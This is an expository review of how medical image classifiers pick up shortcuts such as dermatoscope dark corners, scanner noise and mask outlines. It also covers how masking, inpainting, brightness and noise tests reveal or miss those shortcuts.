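Pewton and Yap, at Manchester Metropolitan University, inspected every image in a collection of 9,810 photographs, half of them melanomas. Pewton and colleagues later took their images with dark corners from this collection. Pewton and Yap found dark corners in 2,631 photographs (27%), including 42% of the melanomas and 12% of the other lesions. A classifier that checked only for dark corners would reach an AUC of about 0.65.

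Straight black bars along the edge show the opposite pattern, appearing in 270 non-melanoma images and only 66 melanomas. A network trained on this collection could therefore gain more accuracy by learning the shape of the border than how dark the edge is.

Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) report a larger count in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*. In ISIC 2019, a widely used public set of 25,331 skin images, they found dark edges in 9,187 (36%) and fitted a circle by hand to the unaffected part of each. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they counted shadows as well as solid corners, and because ISIC 2019 has a different mix of diagnoses.

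The price of a dermatoscope does not predict whether its images will have a dark border. Pewton and colleagues point out that expensive models can produce one, while one of the cheapest has a rectangular view that makes the border easy to avoid.

### Finding and filling the corners

Pewton and Yap's software locates the rim so that it can be removed automatically. It converts the picture to black and white, traces every outline and keeps the one that encloses the largest area, which is usually the edge of the lens. A lesion that touches the rim can dent this outline. The software therefore draws the smallest circle that contains the outline, shrinks the radius by two pixels to exclude the shaded edge, and treats everything outside the circle as rim.

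For medium and large rims, the software next crops away as much of the border as it can while keeping the picture square. A second neural network enlarges the result. The last step, inpainting, fills the remaining corners with invented skin, using one of two standard methods. The Navier–Stokes method uses equations from fluid dynamics to continue lines of equal brightness into the gap. Telea's method works inwards from the edge of the gap and estimates each missing pixel from a weighted average of its known neighbours.

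Pewton and Yap checked the filling by painting rims onto clean photographs from a separate collection, repairing them, and comparing the results with the originals. For large rims, structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, rose from 0.35 before the repair to 0.96 after. For small rims, similarity also improved, but the average absolute error per pixel rose slightly, from 7.6 to 8.1 with Telea's method and 9.5 with Navier–Stokes.

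The effect on diagnosis was less consistent. Pewton and Yap's best network had an AUC of 0.89 with the original images and 0.88 with either kind of filling. Two others had an AUC of 0.82 with the original images and between 0.86 and 0.88 with the filled ones. Pewton and Yap call the differences marginal, which fits the best network better than the other two. Chance differences between training runs could, however, explain part of the gain in those two.

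These scores are a poor measure of whether removal helped, because rims were correlated with melanoma in both the training and validation images. Removing them takes away a cue that could have raised the network's score. An unchanged AUC could mean that the network never used the rim, or that it made better use of the lesion once the rim was gone. Pewton and Yap's heat maps favour the second explanation, since the network's focus moves from the rim to the lesion, but they show only individual examples.

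### A network that had never seen a rim

The later Manchester experiment avoided this problem by keeping images with dark corners out of training. Pewton and colleagues used 6,126 clean images to train and validate a network, 614 of them for validation, and tested it on 4,124 images with real dark corners. Both sets were half melanoma. The AUC was 0.88 on the clean validation images and 0.61 on the images with dark corners, where sensitivity was 0.90 and specificity was 0.23.

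They then filled the corners of the test images and ran the same network again. The results with Telea's method were as follows.

| Share of picture covered by rim | Sensitivity, original → filled | Specificity, original → filled | AUC, original → filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| 1–24% | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.32 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.62 |
| 25–49% | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
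| 50% or more | 0.99 → 0.72 | 0.01 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.68 |

The network classified nearly every image with the largest dark borders as melanoma. Filling in the dark corners cut the number of false positives among the 423 benign lesions in that group from about 419 to about 212, but raised the number of missed melanomas from about 4 to about 118. The same lesions appear in both versions, so the network was responding strongly to the border.

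This result is not evidence of a shortcut, however, because no training image had a dark border, so the network can't have learned to associate borders with melanoma. More likely, it had learned to associate dark areas with melanoma and applied this to the border. That association is reasonable for skin lesions, since melanomas are often dark brown or black, as Pewton and colleagues note. An added-border test can therefore show that a network relies on a border, but not that it learned to do so from its training data.

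For images with the smallest rims, which cover less than 1% of the picture, the AUC was only 0.65, and filling in the rims barely changed it. Most of the drop from 0.88 must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is that the images came from different sources. The non-melanoma images that Pewton and colleagues added to balance the test set came from outside the original balanced collection, and 220 of the clean melanomas came from a different archive. Images with rims may also come from different devices or show larger lesions. Comparing original and filled images therefore gives much better evidence about the rim itself than comparing clean and affected images, which gives little.

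The effect on ranking also differed between the two networks. Adding a dark rim over half the picture left the commercial network's AUC unchanged, while filling in such rims raised the Manchester network's AUC by 0.10. The tests used different networks and lesions, and one added rims while the other removed them, so no single figure describes how much a dark corner harms performance.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, inserted a synthetic "microscope lens" artefact into a chosen proportion of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. They trained ten networks, varying this proportion from 0% to 90%, and estimated how much of the variation in each layer's features the artefact explained after accounting for the diagnosis and other artefacts. As the artefact became more common among the training melanomas, its share of the total importance assigned to artefacts and diagnoses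 at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

The network trained on images without the inserted artefact encoded it in its early layers, but the artefact accounted for less than 1% of the importance in the last two. A linear probe assigned the artefact up to 12% when it was strongly associated with melanoma in the images used for the check, because the probe detected that the network encoded the artefact rather than that it relied on it.

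The Manchester network was also trained without examples of the artefact it was tested on, yet it responded strongly. The findings are compatible if a network's response to an unfamiliar object depends on how closely the object resembles something the network already associates with cancer. A black area covering half the picture may resemble a melanoma more than the inserted lens did.

### What the filling may add

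Pewton and colleagues advise against relying on inpainting because it takes a lot of computation and improved the overall results only slightly (the AUC on all the affected images rose from 0.61 to 0.65 at best). They also say it is unclear what new element the filling introduces.

In the earlier Manchester paper, filling in the rim with Telea's method left a thin black line where the rim had begun, and filling it in with the Navier–Stokes method left a visible change of colour. Cropping and enlarging also alter the magnification and fine texture. If most repaired images in a training set are melanomas, a network could learn to recognise the repair instead of the rim. To test for a similar problem with coloured patches, Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin into images that never had a patch. The same control, applied to images that never had a rim, would show how much the filling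 alone changes a network's output.

### Painted rims and real ones

When Pewton and colleagues raised the contrast of images with natural dark rims, they found patterns radiating from the edge of the lens into the area that had looked black. They suspect that light leaks from the ring of lamps in the dermatoscope, and that the leak would vary with the device, the pressure on the skin and the battery level. A rim painted uniformly black lacks these patterns, so a network may react to it differently than to a natural one.

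The sharpness of the rim's edge also matters. Pewton and colleagues trained one network on images with hard-edged black rims and another on images with blurred rims, then tested both on images with real rims. On the largest rims, the network trained on hard edges had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.13, while the one trained on blurred edges had a sensitivity of 0.39 and a specificity of 0.80. Their AUCs were 0.62 and 0.63, so the large difference at the cut-off again didn't show in the AUC. The first network's heat maps were much brighter over the lesion than over the rim, even though it misclassified most of the benign lesions.

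Painting a dark border onto an existing photograph, as in the 2021 experiment, also breaks the border's usual link with magnification and lesion size. Testing the border's effect requires breaking this link, but the resulting images may show combinations that are rare in a clinic, such as a small lesion filling a heavily bordered picture. A large painted border can also cover part of a lesion that extends towards the edge, so the border is no longer the only thing that has changed.

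Pewton and Yap criticise the 2021 experiment for using only 233 images and one network, and note that its patients were at increased risk of melanoma and mostly fair-skinned. Using one network limits how far the result applies to other classifiers. The number of images matters less than they suggest, because the experiment tested a finished product, so their argument that more data would have produced a more accurate model does not apply.

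### Later versions and newer models

The 2021 figures describe the software as it was then, and the manufacturer may have changed it since. *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, a more recent paper by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, measured how much Moleanalyzer-Pro's output varies in ordinary use, but didn't test dark rims. The team took 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions, rotating the camera, changing the zoom between 30× and 40×, or repeating the shot. The predicted class changed for 7.5% of the images.

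The large rim had changed the class only slightly more often, in at least 19 of the 233 lesions (8%). It pushed scores towards malignancy, whereas the measures used by Zimmermann and colleagues record the size of a change but not its direction. Specificity on their baseline photographs was 87.8%, about the same as with the large rim in 2021, so neither study's specificity is a fixed property of the product.

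Recent experiments have concentrated on other objects in the picture. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* (Jin and Ghassemi, 2025) altered pictures with an image-generating model and found melanoma classifiers more sensitive to ink markings, rulers and patches. Tests of dark corners on foundation models, the large pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks, are hard to find. The nearest equivalent is *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), which studied models that accept both pictures and text. It added blue and purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin to confirm that such markings affected a model's answers.

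The gradient-based method for finding suspicious cues doesn't work on models that customers can use only through an online interface, because companies don't provide those models' gradients. A tester can still add a dark border to a photograph and compare the model's answers to the two versions.

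## Tests with the lesion removed

These tests hide the lesion and keep its surroundings, whereas adding a dark border changes the surroundings. If a classifier recognises cancer by the tumour, its AUC should fall to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when the tumour is hidden. A clearly higher AUC means that something else in the image predicts the diagnosis.

The idea also applies outside medicine. *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) cites a critique of face-recognition datasets in which software could classify images correctly even when they showed no face, hair or clothing, and proposes similar checks for radiology. The name "sanity test" comes from software engineering, where it means a quick test for obviously false results before more demanding tests are run.

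The meaning of a high score depends on which images the developers used for training.

| Training images | Test images | What an AUC well above 0.5 shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion hidden | Lesion hidden | The images contain a usable cue outside the lesion |
| Complete | Lesion hidden | The network can rank patients without the lesion |
| Complete | Lesion only | The network can rank patients from the lesion alone |

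A network trained on images with the lesions removed can use only what remains, so its score measures how well the rest of the image predicts the diagnosis in that dataset. To test whether a classifier trained on ordinary images relies on the lesion, researchers have to black out the lesions in the images they test it on. A low score is then harder to interpret, because the blacked-out area may itself cause errors.

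### Pancreatic cancer without a pancreas

Mahmood and colleagues built a pancreatic-cancer classifier to demonstrate their tests. They combined CT scans of 82 patients from each of two public collections. The normal scans were of healthy kidney donors and other people without pancreatic lesions, and the cancer scans came from a competition for software that outlines organs and tumours.

The classifier passes every slice of a scan through a network already trained on everyday photographs, which turns slice t into a list hₜ of 1,536 numbers. A small trainable network then combines the s slices:

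P(cancer) = σ(b + (1/s) × w · Σ ReLU(U hₜ + a))

Training adjusts U, a, w and b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by s makes the output depend on an average over all the slices. Only about a third of the slices in either collection contain any pancreas, so averaging dilutes the signal from a tumour but not the scanner noise, which is present in every slice. This design may therefore favour equipment cues over the lesion.

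The team prepared four versions of each scan: the complete image, the image with the pancreas blacked out, a crop of the pancreas alone, and an image reduced to noise.

1. Subtract neighbouring slices from each other. They show nearly the same anatomy, so most of it cancels, while random noise does not.
2. Apply a Sobel filter, which highlights edges, to find and remove any outlines that remain.
3. Divide the result into patches of 30 by 30 pixels and keep only the uniform ones. The pixel values in a patch had to form a single peak close to a bell curve (skewness within ±0.1, kurtosis between 2.5 and 3.5), with a standard deviation below 16.
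4. Average the remaining patches into one.
5. Enlarge that patch to 299 by 299 pixels, the size the network requires.

They trained a separate network on each format. The AUCs on held-out scans in the same format were as follows.

| Format | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Pancreas only | 0.82 (0.73–0.92) |
| Complete scan | 0.95 (0.89–1.00) |
| Pancreas blacked out | 0.97 (0.93–1.00) |
| Noise only | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) |

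A sound classifier should do best with the pancreas and fail without it, but these networks did better without it. The score of 0.82 does not measure tumour detection alone, because a crop of the pancreas still contains the scanner's noise.

The likely cause is the choice of collections. All the normal scans came from Philips and Siemens machines, and all the cancer scans came from General Electric machines. This link between machine and diagnosis has no exceptions, unlike the one in the constructed example of two scanners, where a network could still gain by looking at the lesion. Nobody can check the AUC within one manufacturer either, because all its scans have the same diagnosis.

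### What the noise result can and cannot establish

The collections differ in scan timing as well as manufacturer. The normal scans began about 70 seconds after the injection of contrast agent (a dye that makes blood vessels and organs brighter), and the cancer scans began after 80 to 85 seconds. Timing affects the brightness of organs throughout the abdomen, so blacking out the pancreas would not remove the brightness difference between the collections. Subtracting slices should remove most of that difference from the noise images.

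Slice thickness probably affects the noise images. It was 1.5–2.5 mm in the normal scans. The cancer collection's documentation gives 2.5 mm throughout, but Mahmood and colleagues found values from 0.7 to 7.5 mm in the files. Software resampled every scan to steps of 1 mm, and the noise images appear to start from these resampled slices. With linear interpolation, two resampled slices 1 mm apart differ by 40% of the difference between the original slices if those were 2.5 mm apart, and by 67% if they were 1.5 mm apart. The team used sinc interpolation, which is more elaborate but has the same tendency. A noise image may therefore reveal the spacing of the slices as well as the make of the machine.

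Some anatomy could also remain. Mahmood and colleagues chose the thresholds for uniform patches by looking at the results, so patches with faint edges may have passed. The averaging step could also leak information about body size, because the strength of the final noise depends on the number of uniform patches, which depends partly on the size of the patient's organs. Averaging N patches of independent noise divides its standard deviation by √N, so 16 patches leave a quarter of the noise and 64 leave an eighth. These leaks seem unlikely to account for an AUC of 0.98, given that the manufacturer alone separates the two groups perfectly.

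The noise-only network therefore shows that a network can classify this dataset's images using little or no anatomy, much as the mammography model trained only on view markers showed that the markers were a usable cue. The noise-only result doesn't show what the network trained on complete scans uses, because that network learned from different images. The tests across formats provide evidence about that.

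Mahmood and colleagues tested the complete-scan network on scans with the pancreas blacked out. It still performed very well, and not significantly differently from how it did on complete scans. This is good evidence that the network didn't need the pancreas, but weaker evidence that it ignored the pancreas, because individual scores can change while the AUC stays the same, as the experiments with dark rims showed.

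The same network did significantly worse on noise images (p < 0.001). This does not rule out noise as its main cue, because averaging the patches and enlarging them tenfold changes the grain so much that the network may not have responded to it in the usual way. The complete-scan network could also have relied on the brightness of the contrast agent, the reconstruction method or something else that differed between the collections. Mahmood and colleagues say that their tests can detect a wrong reason but are not designed to identify it. Adding noise to an intact scan tests more directly whether a network responds to noise.

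The test set was also very small. Its nine normal patients and eight with cancer form 72 pairs, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.97 amounts to one or two pairs. The study used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five versions of a network on different parts of the data. The patient counts suggest that these parts came from the other 147 patients and that all five versions scored the same 17. The published interval for the pancreas-only network is about as wide as a standard formula gives for 85 (5 × 17) separate patients, and less than half as wide as it gives for 17. The ranking of the four formats is therefore uncertain, but the scores near 1.0 for scans without a pancreas are far too high to be chance.

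Mahmood and colleagues also tested the networks on 116 other patients, half of whom had pancreatic cancer. All 116 were scanned on the same General Electric model, one of the two used for the cancer scans in the original data, so the scanner model could no longer help a network tell patients with cancer from those without. Every network did significantly worse on these patients than on held-out scans in its own format (p < 0.001).

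But the new scans would have been difficult for a sound classifier too. They came from dual-energy CT, which measures the body with two X-ray energies and computes the picture that a single energy would give, and they began only about 40 seconds after the injection. The low AUCs therefore don't prove that the manufacturer was the problem. The patients without cancer also had scans meant for the urinary tract, while those with cancer had scans timed for the arteries, so even a high AUC on this set would not have proved that a network could find tumours.

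### How the outline of a mask gives the lesion away

Blacking out a lesion along its edge leaves a black shape with the same outline. This mask hides the inside of the lesion but shows its margin more clearly than the original image did, so any test of whether a network uses lesion shape has to account for this.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, dealt with the problem in stages. They used 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the public ISIC archive, all resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and trained and tested networks on each of four versions:

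- the ordinary photograph
- the photograph with the lesion blacked out along its outline, which leaves its border and size visible
- the photograph with a black rectangle over the lesion, which hides the border but still shows roughly how large the lesion is
- the photograph with a rectangle of at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the picture, which is meant to hide the size as well

The AUC fell when the lesion was blacked out and fell further when a rectangle covered its outline as well. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the border was an essential feature for classification. The result suggests that a network can use lesion shape when little else is available. It is weaker evidence about a network trained on ordinary photographs, which can also use colour and texture. The rectangle also hid some of the surrounding skin, which could explain part of the further drop.

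With the largest rectangle, the AUC was still above 0.67. Bissoto and colleagues also trained and tested a network on completely black images and got 0.50, which rules out a simple scoring error. Networks trained on the ISIC images and tested on the atlas behaved similarly, though with lower scores. A cue found in only one collection would not help on the other, so the team suspects that both collections share the same bias.

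The benchmark of 0.67 is the AUC that 157 German dermatologists reached on 100 skin images. The comparison is unfair because the dermatologists judged a random selection from the ISIC archive, while the atlas contains many cases that its editors probably picked as clear examples for students. A standard checklist that dermatologists use reaches 0.917 on the atlas images. A more useful comparison is with 0.50, the AUC expected from guessing.

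The largest rectangle also left some clues. Lesions too big for 250 by 250 pixels got a bigger rectangle, and melanomas tend to be bigger than benign lesions. The team also centred each rectangle on its lesion, so part of the rectangle fell outside the frame when the lesion was off-centre. A network could use the rectangle's size and position without any information from the skin. How much these clues contributed is unknown.

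Bissoto and colleagues also tried adding clinical information instead of removing it. They used annotations from the ISIC archive to map five structures that dermatologists look for, such as the pigment network (a mesh of brown lines). Adding these maps to the photographs didn't improve the AUC. Networks given the maps without the rest of the photograph did worse than networks given only the skin around the lesion. This fits the idea that the surroundings contain a strong cue, but the annotations were fairly coarse, and a network may already be able to extract the same structures from the photograph.

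Blacking out the pancreas has the same weakness as blacking out a skin lesion, because the hole keeps the shape and size of what was removed. Mahmood and colleagues removed the whole organ rather than just the tumour because tumours often distort the surrounding contours, but the hole still includes any bulge that the tumour causes. Different annotators also outlined the pancreas in the two collections, and according to another study that Mahmood and colleagues cite, the outlines in the normal collection missed parts of the organ. Some normal scans "without a pancreas" may therefore have contained a piece of it, and a network might learn to tell the two styles of outlining apart.

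### A leak measured in eye photographs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tested directly whether a network responds to the size of a mask. They used Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye taken with three makes of camera. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors check for it by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, the pale hollow in the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

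The first results looked reassuring. All five networks in the table received the same kind of image in training and testing.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, along its outline | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

These scores are roughly what one would want, highest for the disc and near chance without it. The team then enlarged the masks in one diagnostic group's test images and left the other group's masks unchanged. For the network trained on the disc alone, the AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement tested and stayed there at larger ones.

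A small difference in mask size was enough to separate the two groups completely. The network may have learned to use disc size, or it may have reacted to the thin ring of retina that the enlarged mask let through, which no training image contained. The experiment shows that a network can use the correct region for the wrong reason, which comparing AUCs with and without the region would not reveal. It doesn't establish how much of the original 0.78 came from disc size. Sourget and colleagues point out that disc size varies between populations, so a network that relied on it could fail in groups that are rare in its training data.

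Two controls would help measure such leaks. Researchers could train a network on the masks alone, as plain black and white shapes, and see how well it predicts the diagnosis. They could also put a mask of the same size and position on every image, large enough to cover the largest lesion, though this would hide more of the surrounding tissue and more of the cues that the test is meant to detect.

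### Disease outside the hidden region

A classifier that uses no shortcuts should be expected to score an AUC of 0.5 only if everything outside the mask is irrelevant to the disease, which is often untrue. A tumour in the head of the pancreas can block the bile duct and widen the ducts in the liver, and it can spread to the liver. A radiologist might therefore suspect cancer from a scan with the pancreas blacked out, and a classifier that used the same signs would not be using a shortcut. This makes the pancreatic classifier's result on the blacked-out scans weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, but it doesn't explain the result on the noise images, which contain no bile ducts.

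Glaucoma also affects more than the disc, as it thins the layer of nerve fibres that spreads across the retina. Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier study that got good results from photographs with the disc removed. In skin images, the surrounding skin shows age and sun damage, both linked to the risk of melanoma. Bissoto and colleagues considered it unlikely that useful information remained around the lesion, because dermatologists' rules for scoring a lesion don't include anything from the surrounding skin. But those rules cover only what doctors have written down about the lesion, and dermatologists also consider the patient's age.

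Results from chest X-rays are the hardest to interpret. Sourget and colleagues used 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection with two makes of scanner, to train networks to detect five conditions. In some tests they hid the lungs, using either a mask that followed the lungs' outline or a rectangle, and in others they hid everything except the lungs. When a rectangle covered the lungs in both training and test images, the AUC was still 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall.

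The team also applied the network trained on complete X-rays to masked ones. In a preprint of the same work, Sourget and colleagues (2024) report AUCs for effusion of 0.86 with the lungs hidden along their outline and 0.47 with only the lungs visible. A classifier that ignored the lungs could produce these AUCs, but so could a sound one, because the fluid lies outside the lung. A mask that follows the lung can leave the effusion visible when the lungs are hidden and remove it when only the lungs are shown. When the team instead showed the network a rectangle around the lungs, which includes the space between and beside them, the AUC rose to 0.91.

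Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read the masked images, to find out whether they contained signs that a doctor could use. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images where the mask followed the outline of the lungs, and one was an enlarged heart, which such a mask leaves visible. This makes it less likely that the networks were using ordinary clinical signs. But he was the only reader, and he also found complete X-rays difficult to read without knowing the direction of the beam. Networks can also detect real signs of disease that people overlook, so a cue that a doctor misses isn't necessarily spurious.

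An X-ray with the lungs hidden still reveals a good deal about the patient's age and sex and the view, so a model that uses only these details is a better baseline than an AUC of 0.5. The team trained a simple statistical model on birth year, sex and view, without any images. Its AUC was 0.60 for pneumonia, 0.70 for pneumothorax, 0.71 for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), 0.72 for effusion and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. The networks given X-rays with the lungs hidden scored higher, so they used other information as well.

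That something could include the scanner, because the baseline model had no information about the make of machine, which is linked to pneumothorax in PadChest. Sourget and colleagues didn't test this. Their heat maps showed the complete-image network using pacemakers to detect enlarged hearts, and networks using the edges of images for no obvious reason. Heat maps in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* highlighted other cues outside the lungs, including the letters that mark left and right, which looked different in the positive and negative datasets.

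Gradually enlarging the mask gives some idea of where the cues are. For most conditions, the largest drop in AUC came only when the mask covered most of the image. For pneumonia, the network stayed above chance until nothing was visible. This pattern could come from information spread across the whole image, such as noise, overall brightness or the patient's build, or from a marker in the corner.

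Sourget and colleagues expected networks trained on X-rays with the lungs hidden to fail on X-rays from elsewhere, because shortcuts often don't transfer. They tested the networks on 22,004 complete images from ChestX-ray14, an American collection. Networks trained with a rectangle over the lungs scored between 0.52 and 0.58, and those trained on complete images scored between 0.56 and 0.72. But for the networks trained on masked X-rays, the format of the test images was new as well as the source, and networks trained on the lungs alone, which should have learned more about disease, did little better (0.53 to 0.60). Hiding the lungs in the American images too would have separated the effect of changing hospital from the effect of changing format.

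## Adding noise and changing brightness

Hiding a lesion also removes the noise and brightness of the hidden area. A perturbation test keeps the whole picture, changes one property of it and measures how much the classifier's output changes. Brightness and noise are common choices because software can change them in any image without moving the outline of a lesion. Even a classifier that uses lesion shape may well fail when noise is added.

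### The procedure

Software changes brightness and contrast by applying one formula to every pixel value x:

x′ = ax + b

When each pixel value x is replaced with ax + b, raising b makes the whole image brighter, and raising a spreads the greys further apart. Windowing also rescales values this way, but clips them at both ends. To change the contrast without changing the image's average value m, the tester sets b = m(1 − a).

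The formula for noise is

x′ = x + e

where e is a new random number for every pixel, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. About two thirds of the pixels change by less than s.

The tester keeps the classifier and its cut-off fixed, scores each original scan and altered versions of it, and compares the scores pair by pair. If every score drops by 0.05, the drop is easy to see in the pairs but might not be in the averages of two different groups of patients.

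The test should use several strengths, because a single one may be too weak to matter or so strong that nobody could read the image. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026), a test of networks that plan radiotherapy, used values of s from 0.05 to 0.20. The effect of these values depends on the pixel scale, because noise of 0.1 is conspicuous if pixel values run from 0 to 1 but invisible if they run from 0 to 4095. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) calibrates five levels of each alteration by structural similarity, the measure that Pewton and Yap used to check their filled corners. This makes different kinds of alteration easier to compare.

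The tester should report the share of diagnoses that change in each direction, alongside the AUC. Painted dark rims had raised a classifier's scores and its false alarms without lowering its AUC, and noise can have a similarly one-sided effect. Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou (2026), in *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification*, added five strengths of noise to brain CT slices from stroke patients. Average precision, which like the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, ranged from 0.694 to 0.901. But at a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier detected at most 12.8% of the slices with stroke damage, and at some strengths it detected none. The noise may not explain all of the missed slices, because no record survives of how the classifier was trained, and its cut-off may never have suited these images.

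### Two detectors with opposite weaknesses

A hypothetical example shows what the two tests measure. Two detectors examine a strip of ten pixels from healthy tissue, all with the value 100. Detector A uses only overall brightness and reports a lesion if the mean is above 110. Detector B uses only edges, which a network would have to combine to recognise a shape, and reports a lesion if any two neighbouring pixels differ by more than 20.

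Brightening the strip by 15 raises its mean to 115, so A raises a false alarm. The neighbours still don't differ, so B's answer stays the same.

Noise has the opposite effect. If the noise in each pixel is independent with standard deviation s, the mean of n pixels has a standard deviation of s/√n. With s = 20 and a million pixels, this is 20/1,000 = 0.02, so A's mean barely moves. In the strip of ten pixels it would be 6.3, enough for a false alarm about 6% of the time. The difference between two neighbouring pixels contains two noise values, so its standard deviation is 20 × √2, or about 28. Nearly half of all neighbouring pairs therefore differ by more than 20, and B detects false edges all over the image.

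The detector that ignores shape therefore still works when noise is added, while the one that uses edges fails. So the result of a noise test doesn't prove whether a classifier uses shape or contrast.

Edges can also be robust to noise if they are large. Suppose a third detector, C, compares the averages of neighbouring blocks of 100 by 100 pixels. The same noise gives the difference between two blocks a standard deviation of only 0.28, so C can still find the outline of a large mass. The noise test separates fine detail from coarse structure. A lesion's shape can include both, because the lines radiating from a tumour's edge may be only a few pixels wide and its outline hundreds of pixels across.

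Adding a constant to every pixel value (a = 1) leaves the differences between pixels unchanged, which makes it a better test than a contrast change for whether a classifier uses absolute brightness. If healthy tissue contains a harmless brightness step of 16, B doesn't report a lesion. Multiplying every value by 1.5 raises the step to 24, and B then reports a lesion although the outline hasn't moved.

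| Brightness added | Noise added | What the pair of results supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scores change | Scores hold | Reliance on overall brightness or another average over a large area, as in A |
| Scores hold | Scores change | Reliance on fine differences between pixels, as in B: a sharp margin, texture or the scanner's own grain |
| Scores change | Scores change | Reliance on both, or sensitivity to any unfamiliar image |
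| Scores hold | Scores hold | Reliance on coarse structure, which could be the lesion's outline or a large letter in the corner; or alterations that never reached the network |

The second and fourth rows are compatible with a classifier using lesion shape, but none of the four rows establishes that it does. Choosing between the explanations within a row requires another kind of experiment.

The sizes of the two effects are hard to compare. The AUC of *Quantum-SpinalNet*, a mammogram classifier, fell from 0.97 to 0.96 with "low" noise, 0.94 with "medium" noise and 0.95 with reduced contrast. These similar drops don't show that the network depends about equally on fine detail and contrast, because a stronger change of either kind would have lowered the AUC further. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) tested networks that match chest X-rays to written reports and found noise more destructive than blur, rotation,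 or changes of brightness and contrast, but this ranking also depends on how strong each alteration was. The paper attributes the effect of noise to corrupted edges, which fits detector B.

A classifier can also learn noise itself as a shortcut. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small everyday photographs, two classes at a time. They made one fixed noise pattern for each class, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and added it to only 30% of that class's training images. The networks were very accurate on test images with their own class's pattern and did badly on those with the other class's pattern.

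A medical network could learn a scanner's grain in the same way, as the noise-only pancreas images suggest. The noise term e in the formula is a weak test for this, because it differs in every image and resembles neither scanner's noise. A more informative test would add one scanner's noise to the other's scans and check whether the scores move towards the usual diagnosis for the scanner that supplied the noise.

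### When the brightness test is empty

Many programs standardise each image before the network receives it. TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization*, a function in a widely used machine-learning library, subtracts the image's mean m from every pixel and divides the result by the image's standard deviation d:

z = (x − m) / d

Suppose a tester has already changed every x to ax + b, with a above zero. The mean is now am + b and the standard deviation is ad, so

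z′ = (ax + b − am − b) / (ad) = (x − m) / d = z

The network receives the same numbers as before, so its score can't change. The function also sets a minimum for d, but this matters only for almost uniform images. A researcher who concludes from this result that the network is robust to brightness has only tested the standardisation. Stretching every image from its darkest to its brightest pixel, as in the Newfoundland experiment, cancels the change in the same way.

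The exception is clipping, which happens when the added brightness would push a pixel past the top of the scale. Suppose four pixels have values of 100, 150, 200 and 250 on a scale that ends at 255. Standardised, they are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Adding 30 should give 130, 180, 230 and 280, but the last value stops at 255. The standardised values are then −1.43, −0.39, 0.65 and 1.17, so the network receives a different input. Any change in its score comes from the lost highlights, not from the overall brightness.

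Subtracting the same mean from every image in a collection and dividing by the same standard deviation does not cancel a change in brightness, so a tester has to know which kind of standardisation a program uses. The simplest check is to compare the network's input values for the original and altered images.

For a network that standardises each image, a nonlinear change in contrast is a more useful test than a linear one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, replacing x with √x turns 0.25 into 0.50 and 0.64 into 0.80. No linear change ax + b does that to a whole image, so standardisation can't undo it. Nonlinear changes are also closer to how real machines differ, since manufacturers apply their own brightness curves.

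Standardisation also complicates the noise test, because noise increases the spread of the pixel values. If the standard deviation of the noise, s, equals the image's own, the total standard deviation grows by a factor of √2. Dividing by it reduces the contrast of the anatomy to 71% of what it would be without noise, so the test changes contrast as well as noise.

### Noise, filtering and shuffling in mammograms

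*Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (Oleszkiewicz, Makino and colleagues, 2020) reports what it describes as the first study of this kind in screening mammography. The study used New York University's collection of 229,426 exams from 141,473 patients, and two existing classifiers. One takes all four standard views of an exam together, while the other takes one image at a time, picks out suspicious patches with a small network and examines them with a larger one.

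The team trained both on ordinary mammograms and altered only the test images, in four ways:

- Noise with s = 1600, on a scale from 0 to 4095.
- Low-pass filtering, which removes patterns finer than two cycles per millimetre and so blurs the image.
- High-pass filtering, which removes everything coarser than that and leaves only fine detail.
- Patch shuffling, which cuts the image into 64 squares and rearranges them.

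The noise cut the AUC from 0.83 to 0.69 for the four-view classifier and from 0.91 to 0.73 for the single-view one. Both lost a little over 40% of their advantage over guessing. The noise was very strong, with a standard deviation of 39% of the full range, and Oleszkiewicz and colleagues say they didn't choose their alterations for clinical realism.

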